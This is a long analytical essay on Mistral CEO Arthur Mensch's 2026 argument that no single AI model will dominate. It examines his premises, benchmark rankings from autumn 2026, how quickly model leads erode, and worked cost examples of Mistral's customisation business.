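# Arthur Mensch's argument that AI will have no single winner

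## What Mensch argued and what "winning" could mean

Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral, a French company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In an interview with The Economist in July 2026, he argued that economic and geopolitical realities will keep one or two models from dominating AI. The leading American laboratories seem to assume otherwise. WIRED describes them as racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, and spending heavily on a race makes sense only if finishing first brings some advantage. The disagreement matters to any company or government choosing whose models to build on.

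The interview appears to be the mid-July episode of the magazine's science and technology podcast, *How Europe can compete on AI*. The episode's public description summarizes Mensch's position as the claim that a model can be useful without being super-intelligent or American. This is much weaker than the claim that no model will dominate. Bing is a useful search engine, for example, even though Google dominates search. Mensch needs further steps to get from the first claim to the second, and the description doesn't give them. He gave enough reasons on other occasions in 2026 to reconstruct an argument, but he may have put things differently to The Economist, so those remarks are not evidence of what he told the magazine.

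### Mensch and Mistral

Mensch left the AI laboratory Google DeepMind at 30 to found Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. They started the company in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. According to Nolan's (2026) Fortune profile, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, all three wanted to open up a technology they had been building in private for American laboratories. Their first model, Mistral 7B, was free to download and beat a Meta model about twice its size on benchmark tests.

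Free downloads are central to Mensch's argument. A model consists of its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Customers can use a closed model only through its maker or the maker's partners. People, including Mensch, often call open-weight models "open source", but the terms differ because access to the weights does not necessarily reveal anything about the training, as a post on a European Commission site points out. Mistral publishes most, but not all, of its models under an open-source licence.

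Mistral's income comes from companies and governments, and its customers include HSBC and TotalEnergies. According to TIME (2026), it helps customers run models on their own infrastructure, so that sensitive data stays on their premises. Mistral has also moved into compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. In CNBC's *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), Mensch summed up the business as turning "electrons into tokens". A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one, and providers usually bill by the token.

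Mensch has a financial interest in the claim. Mistral would have little left to sell if one or two closed models dominated the market, but if the field stays open, it is one of the few Western companies with a product ready. Butcher (2026) reported in *Mistral's first investor says it is "uniquely positioned" as a Western counterpart* that a September funding round valued the company at more than €21 billion. Investors at that valuation are betting on something like Mensch's view. The French state also has an interest, because eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project': CEO* (2026) notes that it holds an indirect stake. WIRED called Mensch's case for open models self-serving but effective.

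None of this makes him wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, have just as strong an interest in customers believing they need the strongest model. Mensch also sometimes concedes things that do not help his sales. In an interview excerpt on *Arthur Mensch*, a profile page that collects his public remarks, he grants that his own customers use closed models for generic work such as chatbots and come to Mistral for things like designing aircraft, which amounts to admitting that other companies may already have the mass market.

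### How the claim developed

Mensch made the economic half of his argument most fully on 14 January 2026, in Big Technology Podcast's *Who Wins if AI Models Commoditize?* (2026). He thinks AI models are becoming commodities, which are interchangeable products that compete mainly on price, like wheat of the same grade. According to AI Productivity's summary of the episode, *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch*, he reasons that about ten laboratories in the world know how to build such models, that the techniques circulate among them, and that nobody can keep an edge through a model's design alone. He added that competitors were investing billions in "assets that are depreciating fairly fast" (quoted in Global Advisors, 2026).

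Eight days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Mensch told Bloomberg Television that "China is not behind the West". If Chinese laboratories have already caught up, and they give their model weights away, no American company can control the most advanced AI. Other technology leaders at Davos put China months or years behind, according to the report discussed in Slashdot's *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says* (2026). Mensch was the outlier, and he also had the most to gain from open models looking strong.

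By February, Mensch's emphasis had moved to politics. Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026) reported that at the AI summit in Delhi he warned against a few corporations holding too much of the power over AI, and said that countries must own and control their AI systems. This is usually called AI sovereignty, meaning the ability of a country or company to keep using and changing its AI without a foreign supplier's permission. *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026) reports that his Delhi audience was small because nearly everyone preferred to hear the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In that article's blunt summary, his pitch is that the rest of the world should control its own AI and that he can help it do so.

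Fortune (2025) noted that talk of sovereign AI was around when Mistral launched and had grown much louder under the second Trump administration. The theme became more urgent in 2026. In May, Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state". French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* interpreted the alternative he described as a decade as a customer of American and Chinese suppliers. The following month, the US government suspended foreign access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and Mensch told Nolan that this validated what he had been telling customers.

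If economic and geopolitical realities already prevent domination, it is hard to see why Europe has only two years. In July, the same month as the Economist interview, Mensch told a conference in Paris that "the alternative to open source winning is actually a pretty dark world", one in which a few companies become "state-like" and make sure that nobody can compete. He was warning about something he thinks could happen, but in The Economist he forecast that it won't.

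Mensch's forecast and his warning can be reconciled, but only by limiting the forecast. Perhaps the forecast is about models and the warning is about countries, so no single model will dominate, but a handful of American ones together might. Or perhaps the forecast is conditional, and the "realities" include governments and companies doing what Mensch urges, in which case he is predicting that they will take his advice.

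Mensch's remarks in the autumn depart further from his position in July. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reported his warning that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on building frontier models (models at or near the best general ability available at a given date). Earlier in October he had said that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months, as reported in Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). When the company released Large 4 at the end of the month, it made the more modest claim of "frontier" performance among open models in coding and cyber defence, according to a headline in Fortune. Someone who holds that models need not be super-intelligent to be useful can still want to build the best one. But the more Mensch stresses the harm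 of falling behind, the harder it is for him to argue that being behind does not matter much.

### Four senses of winning

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "win", which covers at least four different things.

One sense of winning is having the best model at a given time, which benchmark tables measure. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote on 12 July 2026 that the top few laboratories had been overtaking one another every month or two since the start of the previous year, and that none had a lead it could sustain. If Evans (2026) is right, a company that wins in this sense will not stay ahead for long.

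Winning could mean holding most of the market, measured by users or by spending. It could also mean taking most of the profit, which doesn't necessarily follow from a large share of either. Or it could mean controlling access, where a company or some other actor has the power to decide who may use the technology and to cut people off.

A company can easily lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* finds that ChatGPT has by far the largest market share, while Claude has far fewer users but much higher revenue from each. A hypothetical chatbot with 100 million users who each bring in $1 a month earns $100 million. A rival with 10 million users who each bring in $20 earns $200 million, twice the revenue from a tenth of the users. If the rival spends $250 million a month on compute, it makes a loss despite its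 higher revenue.

Control over access can also be separate from other forms of winning. In June 2026 Anthropic had the model that European governments were scrambling to get, but the US Commerce Department decided whether they could have it.

"No single winner" is also a much easier condition to meet than it sounds. If three American companies each held 30 per cent of the market, no single company would dominate, nor would one or two models, and Mensch's forecast would be correct. That might be good enough for a customer who cares about price, since the three suppliers could undercut one another. But a bank in Frankfurt that worries about being cut off would gain little over having one supplier, because all three would answer to the same government. The worry has a practical basis, since WIRED reports that the restrictions in June reached OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

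Mensch would not count a market shared by three closed American laboratories as a success, however fiercely they competed. In another excerpt on the profile page, he says the real opposition is between closed providers, who promote a centralised AI and export it to the whole world, and an open ecosystem with many contributors. His argument therefore combines an easy claim, that no one or two models will dominate, with a hard one, that nobody will be able to switch off everyone else's AI. Mistral's customers are mostly paying for protection against being switched off.

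### The argument as premises

Put together from his statements over the year, the argument looks roughly like this:

1. Several laboratories can build frontier models, and methods spread among them, so no lead lasts long.
2. When models are about equally good, buyers treat them as interchangeable, and competition on price stops any one maker from taking most of the profit.
3. Most paid work does not need the strongest model, and no single model is the best choice for all of it.
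4. AI that helps with AI research will not let the leader run away from everyone else.
5. Governments and large companies will refuse to depend on a supplier that can cut them off.
6. They will have somewhere else to go, because good open-weight models will exist, along with compute to run them on.

Premises 1 to 4 are economic and concern who has the best model, the most customers and the most profit. Premises 5 and 6 are geopolitical, and the hard claim about access depends almost entirely on them. Even if all the economic premises are true, the three American companies in the example could still be in place.

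Premise 1 would be weakened if one laboratory stayed clearly ahead through several rounds of releases, or if the lag grew between one developer reaching a level of ability and another matching it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave Nolan a reason to doubt the premise. He said the leading laboratories have been accumulating small improvements in method that double or triple the speed of training on the same hardware. Russell thinks a laboratory like Mistral can catch up, but that the lasting advantage lies in testing new ideas quickly and often, which takes a lot of compute. Mensch's argument therefore requires that roughly ten laboratories can afford to keep up, which is more than knowing how to build the models.

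Premise 2 depends on switching cost, which is the money, time and risk involved in replacing one model with another. A company that has built its software, data and habits around one model can find it hard to replace, even with a model that scores the same on every test. In *Up the Stack*, Kapur argues that the laboratories can escape the commodity trap by moving from selling models to selling the applications built on them, and that this locks in customers and weakens competition.

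Some of the best support for this objection comes from Mensch himself. In a LinkedIn post, he warned that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over the companies that use them, though The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* noted that his argument leads conveniently to Mistral's own products. He also wrote that some laboratories use what they learn from stored data to target their most successful customers, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*. Sellers of a commodity such as wheat don't have immense leverage over their buyers, so if the post is right, closed models are not behaving like commodities, at least for companies already using them. One way to test this is to see whether companies leave when an equally good model costs less. Nolan reports some movement in Mensch's favour,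 as firms set up their systems so that they can swap one model for another.

Premise 3 is the closest to the line in the Economist's description. In Mistral's version, small, specialised models do the routine work and larger ones handle tasks that need heavier reasoning. Global Advisors, commenting on one of Mensch's remarks about specialisation, says the laws of machine learning suggest that no single system could solve every problem. That claim is stronger than the argument needs, and nobody has shown it to be true. A general model could take most of the work without being best at everything, if it were good enough and cheap enough that nobody bothered with the alternatives. The premise would be in doubt if companies with access to both kinds of model spent a growing share of their money on the strongest general one.

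Mensch has been open about premise 4. His profile page quotes him as saying, "Do I believe in singularity? I certainly don't." The singularity is a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and he rejects the idea because it assumes there is no friction of any kind. He accepts that AI can speed up research, in some cases on its own, so the dispute is about how much it does so and for whom. He would be proved wrong if a leader's margin widened with each generation of models because it had the best AI to build the next one with. Premise 1 would then be false too, and most of the economic case would fail.

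Mensch supports premise 5 by comparing AI with electricity. He told WIRED that the market is too large for any one country to control without geopolitical instability, and that buyers will want security of supply and several sources, "so that nobody can turn you off". The comparison also partly counts against him, because many companies generate electricity but in most places a single one owns the wires. His claim is also about what countries ought to want, though Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, offers some support for the view that they do want it. Renda attributes Mistral's favourable position to the EU's push for technological sovereignty and to American hostility, and calls the company's performance "not spectacular". If Renda is right, some buyers are already accepting a weaker model in exchange for independence. The premise would look weak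 if the governments that protested in June went back to the same American suppliers and arranged no fallback.

The argument depends heavily on premise 6, because wanting an alternative does not ensure that one exists. The premise would fail if the developers of open-weight models stopped publishing them or fell far behind the closed ones. Much of the recent growth in open-weight use comes from Chinese models such as DeepSeek, so a European company that leaves an American supplier may well end up using a Chinese model. The company would be less dependent on the Chinese developer than it seems, since nobody can take back weights that are already on its machines, though the developer might never release a newer version.

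Hardware is the harder problem. Mistral's new computing capacity runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and Lacroix told Nolan that Mistral has no plans to make its own any time soon. Mensch responds with a less demanding definition of sovereignty. He told Nolan that it means "having some decent weight on the value chain", enough to bargain with and to pay for further research, and that it does not mean isolation. Mistral can meet that standard while renting American technology, but it does not yet meet the stricter standard that nobody abroad can turn it off, and an American restriction on chip exports to Europe would quickly expose that dependence.

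## How long a lead in model quality lasts

Mensch's economic case depends on how quickly an AI model loses its value. Global Advisors quotes the reason he gave in his January remark about competitors' fast-depreciating assets: "because those are commodities". Like a delivery van, a model is worth less every year, and its owner has to earn back what it cost before it wears out. Mensch thinks frontier models lose their value much faster than vans do.

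### The arithmetic of a short lead

How quickly rivals catch up can determine whether a company recovers what it spent on a model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $5 billion developing a model, which then brings in $500 million a month in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running the model) for as long as it leads. The company needs ten months in the lead to get its money back. If rivals match the model after six months and prices collapse, the company will have earned $3 billion, which is $2 billion less than it spent.

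The company would lose that much only if the model earned nothing after rivals matched it, which is probably too pessimistic. Customers who have built software around a model may keep paying for it, perhaps at a discount. If gross profit falls to $250 million a month instead of zero, the company recovers the remaining $2 billion in eight more months and breaks even in month 14. If it falls to $100 million, the recovery takes 20 months, and by then the model may be too old to sell. In general the company breaks even when L × p + T × q = C, where L is the number of months in the lead, p the monthly profit during the lead, T the number of months the model sells afterwards, q the monthly profit in that period, and C the cost of development. Mensch's argument holds only if both L and q are small.

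The example also assumes that $5 billion buys a single model, but laboratories release models in families and reuse some of what they paid for, such as data, software and knowledge of what works, in the next release. Suppose the same $5 billion, plus two updates at $200 million each, keeps the company at or near the top for 15 months. It would spend $5.4 billion and earn $7.5 billion, even though no version stayed there longer than five months.

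The word "because" in Mensch's remark raises a further problem. Phones also lose value quickly, yet Apple makes large profits from them, since an old iPhone is usually made obsolete by a new iPhone. A product can depreciate because rivals sell the same thing for less, as with commodities, or because its own maker sells something better. Only the first kind of depreciation supports Mensch's argument, so it matters who replaces a leading model as well as how soon.

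### First place in the autumn of 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks them by its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In one coding test, a model must change real open-source software in ways its maintainers would accept. The tests are mostly text and in English, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* warns that the score may not apply to every use. Artificial Analysis also calculates the average cost of running each model on a task.

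Scores are only comparable within one edition of the index, because the tests change between editions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, presumably unchanged throughout, scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from early September, and 53 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from the end of that month. It scored 57 when version 5 of the index came out on 27 October.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first when version 5 of the Intelligence Index opened. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and led for twelve days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then came second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third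 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

| Date | Model | Maker | Place on that date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1st | 58 | $10.04 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1st | 59 | $7.76 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1st | 65 | $26.54 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 2nd | about 62 | – |
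| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 3rd | 61 | $6.44 |

By mid-November the scores of Opus 5.5 and Carbon had each risen a point, apparently after a small revision of the index, so the gaps between the October and November rows are slightly smaller than they look.

For individual models, this is close to what Mensch describes. Twelve days is a very short lead, and during it Carbon was available only to users Google had selected. Among companies, the lead was more stable. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first in late July, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported that another Anthropic model led on 1 September. Including the three leaders in the table, Anthropic was first in four of five readings between July and November. The top five models on 27 October all came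 from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google next.

Anthropic's run at the top partly reflects the choice of tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used an index from the research group Epoch AI and put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164. Artificial Analysis ranked the two models in the opposite order. In late November, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. But changing the tests mostly changes the order of the same few American companies.

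Google's recovery is better evidence for Mensch, because it shows that a company can fall well behind and then catch up. Google's previous model in the same class as Gemini 4 Argon scored 30 on the old index. Argon, which came more than seven months later, scored 53 at the end of September, level with GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later Carbon beat Argon by nine points. But few of the roughly ten laboratories Mensch counts have Google's money and chips, so its recovery is weak evidence that the others could do the same.

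Much of the leading models' loss of value came from their makers' own new products. On 17 November OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, less than eleven weeks after Artificial Analysis first tested Astra. Neon, at its second-highest setting, matched Carbon for less than half the cost three weeks after Carbon appeared. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon was also replacing Argon in the Gemini app, about seven weeks after Argon's debut. A customer who moves from Astra to Sol pays far less for the same quality, as Mensch would predict, but still pays OpenAI. Mensch could fairly answer that OpenAI would be slower to undercut its own models if it had no rivals.

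Prices for the strongest models look less like those in a commodity market. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their best models. OpenAI reached that price by setting GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent below its predecessor, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, which looks like competition. But Fable 5.2 costs about four times as much per task as Neon, partly because it writes so much, for a score four points higher. Sellers of a commodity could not charge such a premium. The extra four points are worth paying for if they decide whether a chip design works, but not if the job is sorting invoices. Kan and colleagues think that many tasks already cannot justify Fable 5.2's price, which supports Mensch's view that most work does not need the strongest model.

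### How far behind the Chinese models are

At Davos in January, Mensch called the idea that China lags in AI a "fairy tale". He was nearly right according to the index that Artificial Analysis used until late October, where the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the leader. On version 5 of the index, the same model scored 46, twelve points behind Opus 5.5.

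Even that figure overstates how well open-weight models do, because nobody could yet download Kimi K3.1 Pro. 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Among models whose weights were already out, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both Chinese, scored highest, with 32. This was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model. Even on its lowest effort setting, where it does less work on each answer, Opus 5.5 scored 35, at $0.98 a task. The 26-point gap is the relevant one for a bank that wants a model it can keep whatever the US government does.

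It's not clear why the gap grew so much when the tests changed. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them to public tests, or the questions may have leaked into their training data. Version 5 takes 60 per cent of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, which would reduce either advantage. But Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on two tests that are not private. Kimi scored 37 per cent to Opus 5.5's 68 on a set of very hard exam questions, and 34 per cent to GPT-6 Astra's 63 on a set of scientific research tasks. The research tasks are new to the index, so developers had less time to prepare for them, and tuning could still explain some of that gap. I suspect the bigger reason is that the old tests had become too easy to separate the best models from the merely good ones.

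On some kinds of work, the Chinese models are level or ahead. Kimi had the best score of any model on one of the coding tests in version 5, at 67 per cent. It also beat Carbon, the overall leader at the time, on a test of office work. On the test of acceptable changes to real software, 杨 reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent, slightly more than Google's Argon, though Opus 5.5 reached 46. Mensch's remark was wrong as a general statement about the autumn of 2026, but a company that wants help with routine programming might reasonably conclude that China is not behind.

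### Where Mistral Large 4 stands

Mistral's own attempt to catch up is Large 4. Mistral opened a public preview of the model on 6 October and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It released them on 29 October, according to Maier (2026) in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. Customers could therefore try Large 4 for about three weeks before they could run it on their own machines.

On the day of the preview, Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, wrote that the model put France third in the world, behind the United States and China. This is true if each country is ranked by its best model. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 on the old index, the best score from outside those two countries. Four Chinese developers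 had open models ahead of it. But among individual models, the preview ranked 64th of 225, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

Large 4's score fell from 38 to 25 in version 5 of the index, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). AI agents write that site and no person checks it before publication, but its figures for the other models match Artificial Analysis' own. The new score put Large 4 40 points behind Fable 5.2, seven behind the best downloadable Chinese models, and level with Muse Spark Open, from the American company Meta. That tie is hard to reconcile with Mistral's statement at the preview that Large 4 significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the US or Europe. It also weakens the company's claim, reported in Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best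 open model* (2026), to have the best open model built in the West. In Mistral's partial defence, Large 4 was trained on more than 160 languages and the index is mostly in English. The preview also tied with one of the Chinese models on a separate cybersecurity index, so it may be competitive in the specialised work Mistral wants to sell.

Mensch made his October claim about catching the American giants on the radio station France Inter, two days after the preview. French outlets reported two different versions of it. Journal du Net reported that Mistral would draw level within a few months. *Adieu ChatGPT et Claude* (Rakt, 2026) reported that Mistral was a few months behind, which could stay true forever without Mistral catching up.

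Mensch seems to have had mainly mathematics in mind. He said that Mistral would become much better at it in the coming months, and Rakt took him to mean that its AI would soon produce the same mathematical results as OpenAI's. He also said that training with much more compute allowed Large 4 to work on a task for hours. His forecast was about the next few months of training in one field, and it could be right even if the model he had just launched was not as good as the American ones.

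Mensch was talking about time and the index measures points, so the scores can't settle his claim directly, but they do allow a rough comparison with Google. On scores published a week apart, Large 4 was eight points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google had released more than seven months before Argon. By that measure, Mistral had passed the level Google's larger models had reached in the winter, so "a few months behind" was generous but not absurd. However, the comparison uses the old index, on which open-weight models did better, and Google was well behind OpenAI until Argon. The lag behind Anthropic or OpenAI is probably longer on version 5. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) judged that Large 4 came close to the big Chinese models but could not compete with those two companies.

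### How followers catch up

Mistral and the Chinese laboratories have progressed this far partly because a follower can skip much of the leader's work. The most respectable way to do this is to use published research. Mistral's Large 4 uses a design called a mixture of experts, which divides most of a model's parameters into groups. Maier explains that each token passes through 4 of 128 groups, plus one that every token shares, so only 49 billion of about a trillion parameters are used for each token. This makes a very large model much cheaper to run. Mistral did not have to invent the design, because researchers had published it years earlier. However, papers tend to leave out failed attempts, so a follower can still lose months repeating them.

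Researchers take that knowledge with them when they change employers. Mensch came to Mistral from Google DeepMind, and Global Advisors notes that his two co-founders had both worked at Meta. Contracts can stop researchers from taking code or documents, but the researchers will still remember which promising methods failed.

A follower can also learn from the leader's product through distillation. The follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The leader's model may need many attempts to find a good solution to a hard problem, but the follower can train on the finished solution alone. Distillation works best on tasks that the follower thought to ask about. Laboratories can forbid it in their terms of service and block accounts that seem to be doing it. They can also make it harder by limiting a new model to selected users,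 as Google did with Carbon, or prevent it by keeping the model inside the laboratory.

Compute is also getting cheaper. 商傳媒 reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia processors for about two months, and Maier gives a similar figure of 3,800 processors. Running 4,000 processors continuously for 60 days takes about 5.8 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $23 million at an assumed price of $4 an hour. Mistral's total cost was much larger because it included salaries, data and failed experiments. Still, a follower that needs to recover tens or hundreds of millions of dollars can charge prices that would ruin a company trying to recover $5 billion. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, about a nineteenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their best models.

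In Mensch's argument, a leading model depreciates because followers copy it cheaply, charge little, and force the leader to cut its prices. In the autumn of 2026 the followers were too far behind to do this at the top of the market, and in the cheaper part they had to compete with the leaders' own low-priced models. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, nearly five times Mistral's price for Large 4, but Sol scored 57 to Large 4's 25. A customer who only wants good results at a low price has a strong reason to choose Sol, so Mistral has to find customers who also want something else.

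## Mistral's business: selling control and customisation

Those customers mostly want control over the model and the ability to change it. According to Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026), Mensch said in an Axios interview at Davos in January 2026 that "the model layer is a free layer" and that customisation is what matters. Mistral gives away its models, so its business depends on something like this being true. Much of what it sells is the work done after a customer downloads a model, and customers have to want that work enough to pass up a better model they could rent from Anthropic by the token.

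### From the download to a working system

An insurer that wants AI to read claims and draft replies, for example, can download an open-weight model and install it on machines it owns or rents. Most of Mistral's customers work this way, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). The claims stay inside the insurer's systems, and the model stays the same until the insurer changes it. A closed provider can retire an old version, which would force the insurer to retest everything on the new one.

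The insurer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on past claims and the decisions staff made about them. This adjusts the weights slightly, so that the model's answers come to resemble the examples. Fine-tuning needs far less compute than training from scratch, but the examples have to be good, and collecting them can cost more than the training. Mistral sells a platform for this work called Forge.

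Next, the insurer divides the work between models. A small model can copy a policy number from a form, while a larger one handles a dispute over who caused a flood. A program called a router decides which model gets which task. It can estimate the difficulty in advance, or run the small model first and send the task to the larger one if the answer fails a check. The larger model could come from Mistral, or from a closed American provider if the insurer is willing to send those cases outside the company.

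The insurer also keeps the logs, which record each request, the model's answer and any correction by staff. Mensch told Axios that companies easily automate the ordinary 80 per cent of a process, which impresses executives, but then get stuck on the unusual 20 per cent. The insurer can find those unusual cases in the logs and use the corrected answers as examples for the next round of fine-tuning. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* describes the registry in Mistral's Studio product, which lists the models, data sets and workflows involved.

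All this takes skilled people, and Mensch thinks most companies don't have them, so Mistral supplies its own. Nolan cites a count by the hiring tracker Zeki Data that found a third of Mistral's 168 open jobs were in selling to and working with large companies. This makes Mistral partly a consultancy, and consultancies usually have to hire to grow.

### What the split saves

Suppose the insurer's AI writes a billion output tokens a month, spread over a million tasks. The best Anthropic and OpenAI models cost $40 per million output tokens, so sending them everything costs $40,000 a month, not counting the extra cost of input tokens. Mistral's Large 4 costs $2.10 per million. It is not a small model, but it can stand in for one here because a smaller model should cost even less.

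If Large 4 tries every task first, the insurer pays $2,100. If a fifth of the tasks are too hard for Large 4 and its answers fail the check, redoing them with the frontier model adds $8,000. The total is $10,100, about a quarter of the original bill.

The insurer also needs someone to maintain the router and the checks, which might cost $20,000 a month. If it wants full control, it has to run Large 4 on its own machines instead of buying tokens from Mistral. If eight processors are enough, at the $4 an hour each assumed earlier for training, they would cost about $23,000 a month, whether busy or idle.

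| Arrangement | Monthly cost if a fifth of tasks are hard | Share of hard tasks at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model for everything | $40,000 | – |
| Large 4 first, bought by the token | $10,100 | 95% |
| The same, plus staff | $30,100 | 45% |
| Large 4 on the insurer's own processors, plus staff | $51,000 | No saving at any share |

In general, the saving disappears when the share of hard tasks reaches 1 − (S + K)/F, where F is the cost of sending every task to the frontier model, S is the cost of letting the cheaper model try every task, and K is the cost of staff. At ten times the volume, F rises to $400,000. If the same eight processors could handle that volume, running Large 4 in-house would save money until 89 per cent of the tasks were hard. Control is therefore an extra expense for a modest user but can save a very heavy user money, which helps explain why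 Mistral pursues large companies.

The result also depends on the check catching the cheap model's mistakes. With staff costs included, buying Large 4 by the token saves the insurer $9,900 a month. If each unnoticed mistake costs $10 to correct, 990 extra mistakes a month would cancel the saving, or about one in every 800 tasks that Large 4 finishes alone.

The cheap model doesn't have to be Mistral's either. Letting OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol try everything first would cost $10,000, or $7,900 more than Large 4. Each percentage point of tasks that goes on to the frontier model costs $400, so Sol pays for itself if its failure rate is about 20 percentage points lower than Large 4's. Sol can't improve that much on policy numbers if Large 4 gets nearly all of them right, but it easily could on disputed claims, given how far apart the two models are on general tests.

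Some companies would pay more for a bill they can predict. Nolan mentions a business customer that ran up a $500 million bill for Claude. A company that runs models on its own processors can't run up a usage bill like that. Paul Murphy, an early investor in Mistral, told Butcher that Mistral's models are also relatively efficient to deploy, while some Chinese open-weight models need huge amounts of memory. He said this a month before Mistral released a model with about a trillion parameters, so his point now applies mainly to Mistral's smaller models.

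### Whether one general model could serve everyone

Besides saying that a mixture of models is cheaper, Mensch thinks no single system can serve every company, because much of what a company knows is missing from public training data. His example at Davos was ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print computer chips. Mistral is helping ASML with mechanical and physical engineering, where the useful data includes images and time series (such as sensor readings) that ASML keeps private.

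Private data doesn't always require a private model, though. The insurer could put its policy wording and a few past decisions into the prompt, and a strong general model might handle a claim as well as a fine-tuned one. This works less well for ASML, because years of sensor readings won't fit in a prompt and are very different from the text that language models mostly train on.

General models have done well against specialised ones when the subject is public knowledge. The Decoder notes that they have repeatedly won on specialised tests, as long as their training data covered the field. In 2023, Bloomberg built a finance model using its own archive, and within months OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 did better on several financial tests.

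The best recent evidence for Mensch's argument also comes from finance. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, on judgements by Bridgewater's own investors. According to The Decoder, the fine-tuned model scored 84.7 per cent accuracy on financial documents, against 78.2 per cent for the best frontier model, which means it made about 30 per cent fewer mistakes. It also cost nearly 14 times less to run. Both companies have products to sell and ran the comparison themselves. The Decoder adds that OpenAI or Anthropic could buy or generate similar data and probably retake the lead. But Bridgewater has little reason to sell them its investors' judgement, because that is more or less what its clients pay for.

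A specialised model can also win on price, even if it is no more accurate. A frontier model may read a scanned invoice perfectly well, but it is expensive to use for that, and Mistral sells separate models for documents and speech. Some work doesn't involve language. In May Mistral bought Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up whose models simulate physical systems, and Nolan reports that the purchase underpins its deals with Airbus and BMW. Chatbots don't compete directly with a model that predicts the airflow over a wing, though a chatbot might one day operate the simulation software by itself.

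Mensch's claim is therefore too strong if it means that a general model could never do the work. It is plausible as a claim about cost and about data that companies won't share. Fine-tuned models also go out of date. Bridgewater's lead of 6.5 percentage points might disappear after a few new frontier releases, and the fund would then have to fine-tune a newer open model to regain it.

### The warning about closed providers

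In the July LinkedIn post about "immense leverage", Mensch gave companies a different reason to want their own models. He accused closed providers of going after their most successful customers, forcing customers to let them keep data, and learning from the internal information that customers connected to their models.

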